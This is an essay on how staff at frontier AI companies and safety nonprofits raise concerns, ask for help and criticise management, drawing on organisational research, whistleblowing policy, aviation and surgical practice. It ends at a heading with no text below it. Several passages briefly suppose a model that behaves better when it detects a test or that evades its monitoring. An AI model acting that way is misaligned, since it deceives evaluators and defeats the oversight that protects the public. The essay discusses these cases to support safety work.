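# How staff raise concerns, ask for help and criticise management in organisations building advanced AI

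## The three acts and why AI organisations depend on them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies acknowledge that these systems could cause serious harm, and the people who build and test them are often the first to notice when something is wrong. Researchers who study organisations call it "voice" when someone raises a problem, a need or a disagreement at work with people who have the power to act on it. Voice is broader than whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. An engineer who asks for two more weeks to finish a test is using voice, but she isn't whistleblowing.

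### Concerns, requests and criticism

Staff raise concerns to report a danger, ask for help to get the means to do their work safely, and criticise management to dispute a decision or the conduct of the person who made it. People confuse these acts because one employee can do all three in the same meeting, but each needs a different answer.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company notices that a new model behaves better when its instructions look like a test than when they look like ordinary use. If she tells the head of safety, she is raising a concern. Her claim may be true or false, so somebody has to investigate it, decide whether to hold the model back in the meantime, and tell her what they found.

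Now suppose a team has ten days to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its leader says the job takes six weeks and twice the computing power. That is a request, and there may be nothing to investigate, because the manager can believe the leader and still have no spare computers. The team needs a decision. The manager can grant the time and computing power, narrow the task, or take responsibility for launching with part of the testing undone. If she only sympathises, the team is no better off, but she thinks she has dealt with the matter.

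Criticism may contain no new information. A researcher may have read the same test results as the vice-president who approved the launch, but think the approval was a mistake, or that the vice-president chose what counted as a pass to fit the launch date. More fact-finding probably won't settle this. The company should explain the decision to the researcher and have someone other than the vice-president review it, because few people are good at judging complaints about themselves.

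One act easily leads to another. The evaluator's concern leads to a request when she needs computing time to check it, and to a criticism when the head of safety turns her down. A company that offers only a misconduct hotline may handle her concern fairly well, but it gives her nowhere to take the request or the criticism.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the economist's standard account of the choice facing a dissatisfied member. Someone who thinks that a firm, a club or a state is getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes members put off leaving and so gives them more reason to complain. People usually complain less when it is easier to leave.

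An organisation learns much less from exit than from voice. Hirschman (1980) contrasted the rich detail of a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". A company that loses three safety researchers in a few months can guess that they were unhappy, but it does not find out which test they had stopped trusting. It may not even notice the unhappiness. Hirschman pointed out that when dissatisfied customers move among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Something similar could happen when researchers move between rival AI companies with similar practices.

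Hirschman also gave two reasons to expect voice where safety is at stake. If a firm's food starts to taste worse, customers go elsewhere, but a health hazard makes people protest, because they sometimes experience acting for the public good as a reward instead of a burden. His second reason was producers' ignorance. His example was day care for small children, where demand had arrived before anyone really knew how to meet it, so the task was as much to educate providers as to protect parents. Advanced AI fits that description rather well, because companies are selling systems they are still learning how to make safe.

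But people are also tempted to leave the effort to others. Hirschman observed that people who seem apathetic often care considerably but expect someone else to act. It is easy to expect this in a company where two hundred people have seen the same worrying result.

Hirschman had mainly customers and citizens in mind, and his scheme fits employees less neatly. An employee who complains risks more than the few hours a customer might lose, because she is complaining to the person who sets her pay. Managers can also mistake voice for disloyalty, which leads loyal employees to keep quiet. Whether staff speak up then depends heavily on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that no one will be punished for asking, admitting a mistake or disagreeing. Employees can also combine exit and voice by resigning and then explaining why in public, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement,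 a contract that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign such agreements.

### What outsiders cannot see

Staff speaking up matters more because regulators, academics and journalists cannot always find the same problems from outside. They often can for released products, but frontier AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and argues that the internal version can carry the greater risk. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may give it permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs.

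The period of purely internal use can be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with a marked ability to find and exploit software flaws, from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. During those six weeks, nearly everyone who could have noticed a problem with it presumably worked for Anthropic. The period seems to have shortened since GPT-4, though outsiders often cannot tell by how much. The published figure for GPT-5, three weeks, covers only the time that the outside evaluator METR had access before release.

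Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, reporters write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper point out that a system used only inside a company gets none of this scrutiny. They describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information to oversee a company but can only compel it to provide that information through oversight. Under a federal bill introduced in September 2025, for example, officials could demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicines, where companies must file trial protocols with the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

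In April 2025, the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. Since then, California has enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act. Under nearly identical provisions in the two laws, companies periodically report to the authorities on risks from internal use. These reports are summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking them independently. A year after the primer, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still described the lack of visibility as a serious obstacle to governing these systems. The employee who ran an evaluation can tell whether the summary of it is accurate, but at present hardly anyone outside the company can. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that without whistleblowers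 the public would probably never learn whether companies keep their voluntary promises.

Insiders are not sufficient on their own. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own technology. Outside evaluators are far more numerous and varied, and they don't depend on the company for their living. They may well be better at discovering how a released model treats people unlike its makers. But they cannot report that a manager cut a test short or left an awkward result out of the write-up.

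### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies made this case publicly on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The four signatories still at OpenAI all signed anonymously, an example of the problem the letter described.

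Their argument starts from what the companies know. The companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. At the time they had only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. That left staff among the few people who could hold them to account. Yet broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from taking their worries to anyone except the company itself, and ordinary whistleblower law gave little help, because it concentrates on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks in question. The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

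1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with economic benefits that have already vested.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise these concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
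4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Where an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Where none exists, they keep the freedom to go to the public.

William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, explained the letter's principles through invented cases in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A telephone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling does not count as anonymous. An employee follows the principles if she reports through the proper process, hears nothing within the 30 days the company set for a reply, and then speaks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. An employee who posts trade secrets online without ever trying the process does not follow them.

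Saunders wanted companies to encourage open criticism as well as refrain from punishing it. He imagined a company that invites staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, including its faults. If managers quietly reprimand staff for negative posts, only positive ones will remain, and readers will have no reason to believe them. He also thought that discussing small problems openly is better for the company, since a cover-up can become a bigger story than the original fault.

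The principles suit raising concerns better than asking for help or criticising management. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, and his examples of misuse include an employee who fills her monthly post with complaints about her manager that are unrelated to the systems she works on. That seems a fair limit on public posts, but much criticism of management then has to go elsewhere. The letter also doesn't help a team that needs more time to test, unless the team presents its request as a warning. The letter was itself public criticism, and AI company staff used this form of criticism again in 2026.

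### How AI companies compare with other high-risk industries

Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals, space agencies, oil companies and manufacturers have worked on these problems for decades, and AI companies are similar enough to learn from them. Severe accidents are rare in all of these fields, so managers can learn little from a clean record about how close the last near miss came, and much of the available warning comes from small anomalies that staff report. Everyone also works under schedule pressure. Customers and rivals create reasons to keep a launch date, while the case for delay rests on something that hasn't happened yet. Managers also depend on specialists who understand the equipment better than they do, so they may never learn about a problem that a specialist doesn't report.

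The differences matter at least as much. A pilot who refuses to take off can usually cite a rule that her airline did not write. The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish a framework and follow it but, as Delaney and colleagues note, set no minimum standard for its contents. An evaluator who cites the framework is therefore relying on a document that her employer wrote and can revise.

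Experts also disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI, according to Bommasani and colleagues, who describe the science of evaluating models as immature. A gas reading above the limit settles most arguments on an oil platform, but two competent people in an AI company can look at the same strange test result and disagree in good faith about whether it means anything. Concerns then quickly turn into criticism, because the dispute moves from the result to the manager's judgement of it. It also becomes hard to tell whether a manager weighed a warning before rejecting it or never wanted to hear it.

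Many AI staff hold large equity stakes in their employers. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a cause, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. By Hirschman's reasoning, the expense of leaving should encourage voice, since people who cannot afford to leave have more reason to fix problems where they work. But the payouts also depend on staying on good terms with the employer. Staff therefore risk losing money whether they leave or speak up, which makes silence the safest choice financially. Equity also gives them a personal stake in launches that their warnings might delay.

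Secrecy is the hardest difference to argue with, because some of it serves safety. Delaney and colleagues treat employees and contractors with privileged access as one of the two main threats arising from internal models, the other being misbehaviour by the models. They want companies to report on how they vet staff, restrict access and log activity. Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Saunders tries to separate the two by distinguishing trade secrets, which would let a competitor copy the system, from the much larger body of confidential information that includes internal discussions and safety measures of no competitive value. The distinction seems right but will be hard to apply in some cases. A full account of how a model evaded its monitoring also reveals part of how the monitoring works, and companies that log file copying to detect theft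 will also detect employees copying evidence of a danger.

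## Why staff stay silent

Equity and secrecy give AI staff special reasons to keep quiet, but people in ordinary firms keep quiet too. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used that term for employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. They argued that a whole workforce goes quiet because colleagues come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it changes nothing.

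Morrison and Milliken's article offers a theory and no new data. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version for general readers, traces both beliefs back to managers. Managers find bad news more threatening and less credible when it comes from a subordinate, and many also assume that staff are self-interested, that senior managers know best and that agreement is a sign of health. So they rarely ask staff what they think. Staff then decide among themselves what this lack of interest means, often from second-hand information. If someone objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, her colleagues tell each other that she missed it because she objected, which may be false. Meanwhile, managers hear no complaints and conclude that everyone agrees.

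### Fear and futility

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their superiors. Thirty-four could recall at least one, and most gave several reasons for staying silent. About 30% feared being labelled something such as a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion.

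Fear of punishment ranked below fear of being labelled and fear of damaging relationships as a reason for silence, although discussions of whistleblowers focus mostly on punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that a label can harm someone's career without any decision by management. In their account, colleagues trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get the cooperation her work depends on, which hurts her results and eventually her career. Laws against retaliation can do little about colleagues who have merely become less helpful.

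The interviewees found criticism of people hardest to voice. Of them, 37.5% had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, and 22.5% about disagreeing with a company policy or decision. Several could discuss a specific task freely but not the organisation as a whole. The sample was small and fairly young, and came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common silence is elsewhere. The researchers suspected that, if anything, their interviewees under-reported silence, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

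Detert, Burris and Harrison analysed a survey of 439 full-time employees in the United States and found that futility was a more common reason for silence than fear. More than 25% had withheld feedback on routine problems and improvements because they thought it a waste of time, and about 20% because they feared the consequences. Burris and a co-author, quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015), found a wider gap in one multinational, where futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear.

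These results conflict less than they seem to. Milliken and colleagues counted several kinds of fear separately but treated futility as one category, so fear in total may well have outweighed futility in their interviews. The survey covered routine matters, where staff have less to fear. Neither study shows whether fear or futility would do more to keep an evaluator at an AI company silent about a launch they think is unsafe. Fear presumably grows with the stakes, but so may the sense that speaking up is futile, since a launch date is harder to change than a badly designed form.

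Reducing one cause of silence may not reduce the other. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled 162 papers and found that how much people speak up is only weakly related to how much they hold back (a correlation of about −0.15). Speaking up was associated mainly with believing it would have an impact, and holding back mainly with a lack of psychological safety. The same engineer can raise four problems in a month and keep quiet about a fifth, so a manager whose team talks a lot may still not hear what she most needs to know. In the survey by Detert and colleagues, 42% of respondents spoke up from time to time but also held back when they saw nothing to gain.

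To reduce fear, a company can protect the jobs of people who report, keep their names confidential and train managers not to snap at people who bring bad news. None of this helps someone who expects her report to be ignored. She needs the company to tell her what it decided and why, and to see that reports sometimes lead to changes.

Researchers disagree about anonymity, which mainly addresses fear. Morrison and Milliken recommend formal ways to speak up anonymously. Detert and Burris, quoted in Associations Now's *Can the Suggestion Box Be Saved* (2016), object that an anonymous scheme reminds everyone that speaking openly is unsafe. They may be right about companies where staff have little fear to begin with. Where staff already expect reprisals, ending the scheme would only remove the one route they might use. But if nobody responds to anonymous submissions, staff who think speaking up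 is futile will still think so.

The person who can convince staff that speaking up is safe may not be the one who can convince them it is worthwhile. Detert and Treviño's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* drew on 89 interviews at a large high-tech firm, where employees explaining their beliefs about speaking up mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. A kind team leader can remove much of the fear, but she can't do much about the sense of futility if someone three levels above her decides on launches and never answers concerns.

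### The rules people apply before they speak

Some people stay silent without weighing anything up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, ran a survey to see whether other people held the same beliefs, and then built questionnaire measures for five of them. The measures helped to predict silence even after the researchers had allowed for the usual explanations. The blog From the pages, in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five, which amount to these rules:

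- Assume that the boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Expect speaking up to damage your career.

In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Amy Edmondson, the Harvard researcher most closely associated with the subject, describes interviews with more than 230 employees from every level of a multinational technology company. They had held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. "Fear" doesn't always describe what stopped them. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers' explanation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

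The rule about solid data could do particular harm in an AI company, where an early sign of danger will often be an odd result that nobody can yet explain. An evaluator who waits for proof may wait until after the launch, and she will probably think she is being professionally careful. Her manager would do better to say explicitly that half-formed worries are welcome, and then to welcome the first few that staff raise, than to promise that nobody will retaliate, which doesn't address her reason for waiting.

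It is uncertain whether managers can unteach such rules. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn them early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues think workplaces also shape the rules. For *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, they surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations. Members of the same team or organisation tended to hold similar rules, and teams with more open managers held them less strongly. That is encouraging, but the survey did not follow people over time, and the researchers knew of no study of these rules that had.

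### What the correlations leave open

Most research on psychological safety shares a weakness with the hospital study that started much of it. That study, Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), compared drug errors across eight hospital units. Medical investigators measured the errors while Edmondson measured how well each team worked. She expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but detected errors were higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager and unit more highly.

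According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. Edmondson had a second researcher, who did not know her findings or hypotheses, interview and observe the staff. He found large differences in how people treated mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the more punitive units who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old" after making an error. In the open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

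Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on at least two things: how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. (The same ambiguity makes it hard to interpret the number of concerns that an AI company receives.)

Her reading is plausible, especially since the second researcher did not know her results. But it rests on a correlation across eight units, which may have differed in other ways. According to CIO Insight, nurses in the two units with the most reported mistakes told the interviewer that they were never afraid to speak because the drugs were so toxic. If so, some of the openness came from the kind of medicine they practised, and a good manager on another ward might not reproduce it. The study also could not show that the open units gave safer care. Staff have to reveal errors before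 anyone can learn from them, but revealing errors does not guarantee learning.

In 1999 Edmondson extended the idea from hospitals to 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors, and also tended to perform better. In 2017 Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people, and found that psychological safety was associated with learning and information sharing across many kinds of workplace. The association is very unlikely to be a fluke in a sample that large, but it doesn't show that safety is the cause. Success may make a team feel safe, or a contented employee may rate everything on the questionnaire highly.

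NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, See and Pan, which found that people hold back more when they feel powerless. The effect was considerably smaller when people saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. Experiments are better than surveys at separating cause from effect, though laboratory volunteers aren't risking their careers. Sherf and colleagues replicated their main findings in a six-month panel and tested for reverse causation. It is reasonable to expect that more open managers will hear more from their staff. It is much less clear how much more, or whether this would hold for a warning that could stop a launch.

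### A calculation with invented numbers

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weights each possible outcome by its probability. An example with invented figures shows how fear and futility interact when equity is at stake.

An employee holds $1 million of unvested equity, meaning shares that become hers only if she stays long enough. She finds a flaw in a safety test and would pay $500,000 to see it fixed. She thinks reporting it has a 10% chance of getting it fixed and a 10% chance of costing her the equity. The expected benefit of reporting is therefore $50,000 and the expected loss is $100,000, so she keeps quiet.

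| What the company does | Chance of a fix | Chance of losing equity | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Halves the risk | 10% | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| Doubles the chance of a fix | 20% | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Removes the risk | 10% | 0% | $50,000 | 0 | +$50,000 |
| Triples the chance of a fix | 30% | 10% | $150,000 | $100,000 | +$50,000 |

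Doubling the chance of a fix benefits her as much as halving the risk of losing the equity, and tripling that chance benefits her as much as removing the risk. More generally, she speaks when *pV* is greater than *qL*, where *p* is the chance of a fix, *V* is its value to her, *q* is the chance of losing the equity and *L* is the equity's value.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is still worth more to her here ($10,000) than raising the chance of a fix by one point ($5,000), because she stands to lose twice as much as she would pay for a fix. But the risk can fall by only ten points, while the chance of a fix can rise by ninety. And if she thinks there is no chance of a fix, she has no reason to speak, even with perfect protection.

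The example leaves out several practical considerations. She should count only the extra chance that her own report adds, which is small if she believes that one of two hundred colleagues will report the same flaw. Fear may also distort her estimates. Milliken and colleagues cite research suggesting that frightened people recall information that fits their fear and so overestimate the danger. Finally, *p* and *q* probably move together, because staff who see a colleague raise a problem, get a proper answer and keep her job will revise both estimates. One well-handled case may therefore do more to encourage reporting than a good deal of policy.

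### Asking for help

Asking for help reflects on the person who asks, whereas a concern is mostly about a fault in something else. Fiona Lee, a psychologist who studied help-seeking in papers published in 1997 and 2002, treats this as a social risk, because asking can make a person look incompetent or dependent on others. Edmondson listed the fear of seeming incompetent among the barriers to raising safety concerns at a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

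For the team leader with ten days to run a six-week test, asking for more time may sound like admitting that her team is slow if other teams have met similar deadlines. Those teams may have cut their tests short and hidden it because they also feared seeming slow. If so, everyone sees results arriving on time and concludes that ten days is enough.

Whistleblower protections do little for an employee who needs more computing power. She can't ask anonymously, because the computing power has to go to someone. She expects people to think slightly less of her for asking, which the law can't prevent, but she doesn't expect to be dismissed. It would help more if senior researchers asked for help in front of her, or if managers asked every team what it lacked, so that answering no longer seemed like admitting a failing.

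Psychological safety may also matter most for the people least sure of themselves. Enno Siemsen and colleagues, whose research Edmondson describes in HR Magazine, studied several American manufacturing and service companies and found that a safe workplace helps people speak up even when they lack confidence in what they know. Edmondson adds that safety need not mean lower standards, and describes high standards without safety as an "anxiety zone" where people hide their difficulties and the work gets worse. AI companies hire people who have rarely been the weakest in a group, and such people probably don't find it easy to say that they are stuck.

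### What AI staff say about their own companies

In 2025 a group that supports AI whistleblowers described interviews with current and former insiders at frontier AI companies. It said that many employees did not know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting channels, and suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences from using an official channel and thought dismissal less likely.

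This evidence is thin. The group did not say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or what it asked. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the group was campaigning at the time for companies to publish their policies. So the interviews can't support an estimate of how many AI employees are unaware of their reporting channels, or a ranking of companies. They do suggest that the fear and sense of futility found in ordinary firms also exist in AI companies, and that some employees don't know how to raise concerns, which is much easier to fix. Companies should explain the procedure to everyone, so that employees like the one who did not dare to ask don't have to draw attention to themselves by looking for it.

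*“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026) invites junior staff at AI safety organisations to complete a four-minute anonymous survey about what they withhold and why. It contains no results, and its premise that prestige causes the silence is a hypothesis. It also attributes the silence of the 85% of interviewees in the 2003 study who had kept quiet entirely to fear of social consequences, although a quarter of the sample had mentioned futility. A survey designed on that assumption could easily miss staff who stay silent because they think speaking up is futile.

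### Small nonprofits

Many of the organisations James-Hartree had in mind, such as METR and Redwood Research, are small nonprofits that study or test AI systems. Their staff have no equity to lose by speaking up. But a junior researcher may work with the person whose papers brought her into the field, and it takes courage to tell him that his favourite research programme is failing.

She may also depend on him for her next job. If one funder supports both her employer and most of the places she could move to, a reputation as a troublemaker can follow her across the field, even if nobody meant to punish her. In the calculation above, her prospects of working on the problem at all would replace the $1 million of equity as what she stands to lose, and some people would value those prospects more highly.

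Speaking up can also seem futile in a small organisation because staff may have nobody independent of the founder to turn to internally. In a large company, an employee whose boss ignores her can, at least in principle, go to another department. In an organisation of twelve people, the founder may run the research, set the salaries and know every board member personally. Staff could take criticism of the founder to the funder, but they may reasonably fear that the funder would close the organisation, which would harm their colleagues as well.

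Some of this also happens outside AI. One nonprofit employee whom Milliken and colleagues quote said that staff generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process. Another became more cautious about speaking after suggesting new ideas in a meeting and receiving unkind emails in reply. In a small nonprofit, a single person can change the habit quickly. A founder who thanks a junior researcher for finding an error in the founder's own paper, and then corrects it, addresses both the fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile. A funder can help by telling staff in advance that their organisation will not lose its grant just because they report a problem, provided that the funder means it.

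## Speaking up during ordinary work

Since the 1980s, airlines have trained crews to question each other as part of the job, in what they call crew resource management (CRM). A founder can change a small office by thanking people for finding mistakes, but an airline with thousands of pilots needs training because it can't count on every captain having that temperament.

### Crew resource management

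Two accidents did much to bring it about. In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain had begun his take-off without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said that it was, and nobody questioned him further. In December 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while working on a landing-gear problem, until they ran out of fuel and crashed.

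*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that American investigators blamed the Portland crash partly on the captain, who failed to accept input from his juniors, and partly on the flight engineer, who was not assertive enough. Training only the juniors to speak up would not have fixed the captain's failure to accept their input. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started the first comprehensive American training programme in 1981.

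Airlines teach junior pilots to escalate a challenge in steps. One common version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

| Step | On a flight deck short of fuel | In an AI evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: ask a question | "How much fuel will we have when we land?" | "Could the model tell that this was a test?" |
| Alert: name the danger | "If we circle again we may not reach the runway." | "If it could, this pass doesn't mean much." |
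| Challenge: reject the plan and offer another | "We have to land now, whatever the gear is doing." | "We shouldn't sign this off. We should rerun it first." |
| Emergency: act | The co-pilot takes control. | The evaluator calls a halt. |

The first step needs no proof, which helps people who believe they shouldn't speak without solid data. The second is blunter, which helps juniors who might otherwise keep hinting until it is too late. A captain who has learned the same steps can recognise that bluntness as a warning rather than insolence.

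It is hard to show that any of this prevents crashes. Helmreich and colleagues thought accident rates could never show whether it does, because accidents are too rare and training programmes vary too much. In an invented example, an airline expects five serious accidents in a decade, and training that halves the risk would reduce that to two or three. But even if the training does nothing, the airline has about a one in eight chance of having two or fewer, so a good decade is weak evidence that the training works. Counting catastrophes would be even less informative for an AI company, which hopes never to have one.

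Researchers measured how crew resource management (CRM) training affected pilots' attitudes and behaviour. Helmreich and colleagues trusted observations from normal flights, when the pilots' jobs were not at stake, more than simulator examinations, because crews can show good teamwork while an examiner watches and drop it the next day. The flight observations showed that CRM training changed behaviour in the desired direction if it included simulator practice and refresher courses. Attitudes also improved, but when the researchers surveyed pilots again several years later, acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had taken refreshers.

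The researchers could only guess at the reasons. Managers and examiners may not have supported the training. Airlines had also extended the courses to cabin crew and others, which may have obscured the original purpose. When the researchers asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better", with no mention of catching errors.

Early courses borrowed heavily from management training, and some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Later courses were more practical and met less resistance, but every airline still had a few pilots who rejected the ideas. Their colleagues and managers knew who they were (one nickname was "Drongos"), and remedial training did little to change their attitudes. An AI company probably also knows which senior people its staff are afraid to contradict. If another workshop is unlikely to change them, the company would do better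 to stop putting them in charge of safety reviews.

Courses that airlines imported had less effect than those they built around their own operations, and American courses worked especially poorly in countries where juniors regard questioning a superior as disrespectful. AI companies recruit worldwide, so some of their staff may need a manager to ask them directly, rather than just a general invitation to speak.

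### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed the idea of setting a fixed time to speak up. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on a test of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. The team stops before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At the second stop, everyone confirms that they have introduced themselves by name and role. The surgeon then describes the critical steps, the anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient, and the nurses raise any concerns about sterility or equipment.

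A nurse who is worried about the equipment no longer has to interrupt a surgeon, because the list gives her a turn to speak. She can also use it to ask for something that is missing.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at all eight sites, but the fall was statistically significant at only three.

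These results are striking for a checklist that each hospital introduced within a month, but the study was not randomised. The researchers compared the same operating rooms before and after the checklist was introduced, because staff moving between rooms would have carried the new habits with them. They thought a general trend towards fewer complications was unlikely in less than a year. They also found that having a researcher in the room did not explain the fall in complications. They could not rule out that teams did better because their own colleagues were checking on them, but this is a weak objection because the checklist works partly by making colleagues check on each other.

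A bigger difficulty, for anyone interested in speaking up, is that the checklist combined conversation with several purely medical steps. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The antibiotics could explain that fall without any change in how staff talked to each other. At another hospital, staff were already carrying out all six measured steps for 94% of patients, and this hardly changed, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The talking may have helped there, or something else may have changed. Haynes and colleagues couldn't determine which, because they could not measure how faithfully teams did the introductions and briefings.

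*Surgical checklists*, a 2013 paper on human factors, called evaluations of the list "overwhelmingly positive". A far larger study by Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared hospitals across Ontario before and after they adopted checklists, and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications. It covered 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies.

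The two findings on deaths conflict less than they seem to. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Most of the improvement in survival came from the poorer hospitals, which had more room to improve. The findings on complications are harder to reconcile, because complications at the richer hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and one of those hospitals was in Toronto. Results from other studies are also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery roughly halved but overall deaths did not fall.

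### Going through the motions

One plausible explanation for the Ontario result is that many teams used the list without taking it seriously. If a surgeon reads all 19 items aloud while nobody listens, the record looks the same as if everyone had stopped to think. The 2013 paper had already noted that hospitals sometimes used the list less well than its designers intended.

Each of the eight pilot hospitals also had a local leader and the backing of its administration. Researchers showed each leader where the hospital was falling short before asking anyone to change, and then visited in person. A hospital whose management orders staff to use the list gets none of this support, and its staff may reasonably conclude that management just wants the form completed.

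Supporters of checklists can always blame a failure on half-hearted use. The Ontario hospitals may instead have already been doing most of what the list required, or the original study may have overstated the benefit. There isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. But staff in any industry can follow a routine while ignoring its purpose, and the pilots who had forgotten what CRM was for suggest that this happens easily.

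In an AI company, the obvious place for staff to raise concerns is the launch review, where managers decide whether a model is ready for release. Suppose twelve teams must each tick "no outstanding concerns". After a few launches, everyone will know that a missing tick means an awkward call from someone senior. The company would learn more by asking each team a question with no safe standard answer, such as what it would test next if it had another week. The chair could also ask the person who ran the tests before asking her manager, and give his own opinion last.

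Reviews that never change anything are a useful sign of trouble. If twenty launch reviews in a row have ended without a delay, an extra test or a changed safeguard, either the models were unusually well prepared or people have stopped raising problems at the meetings.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

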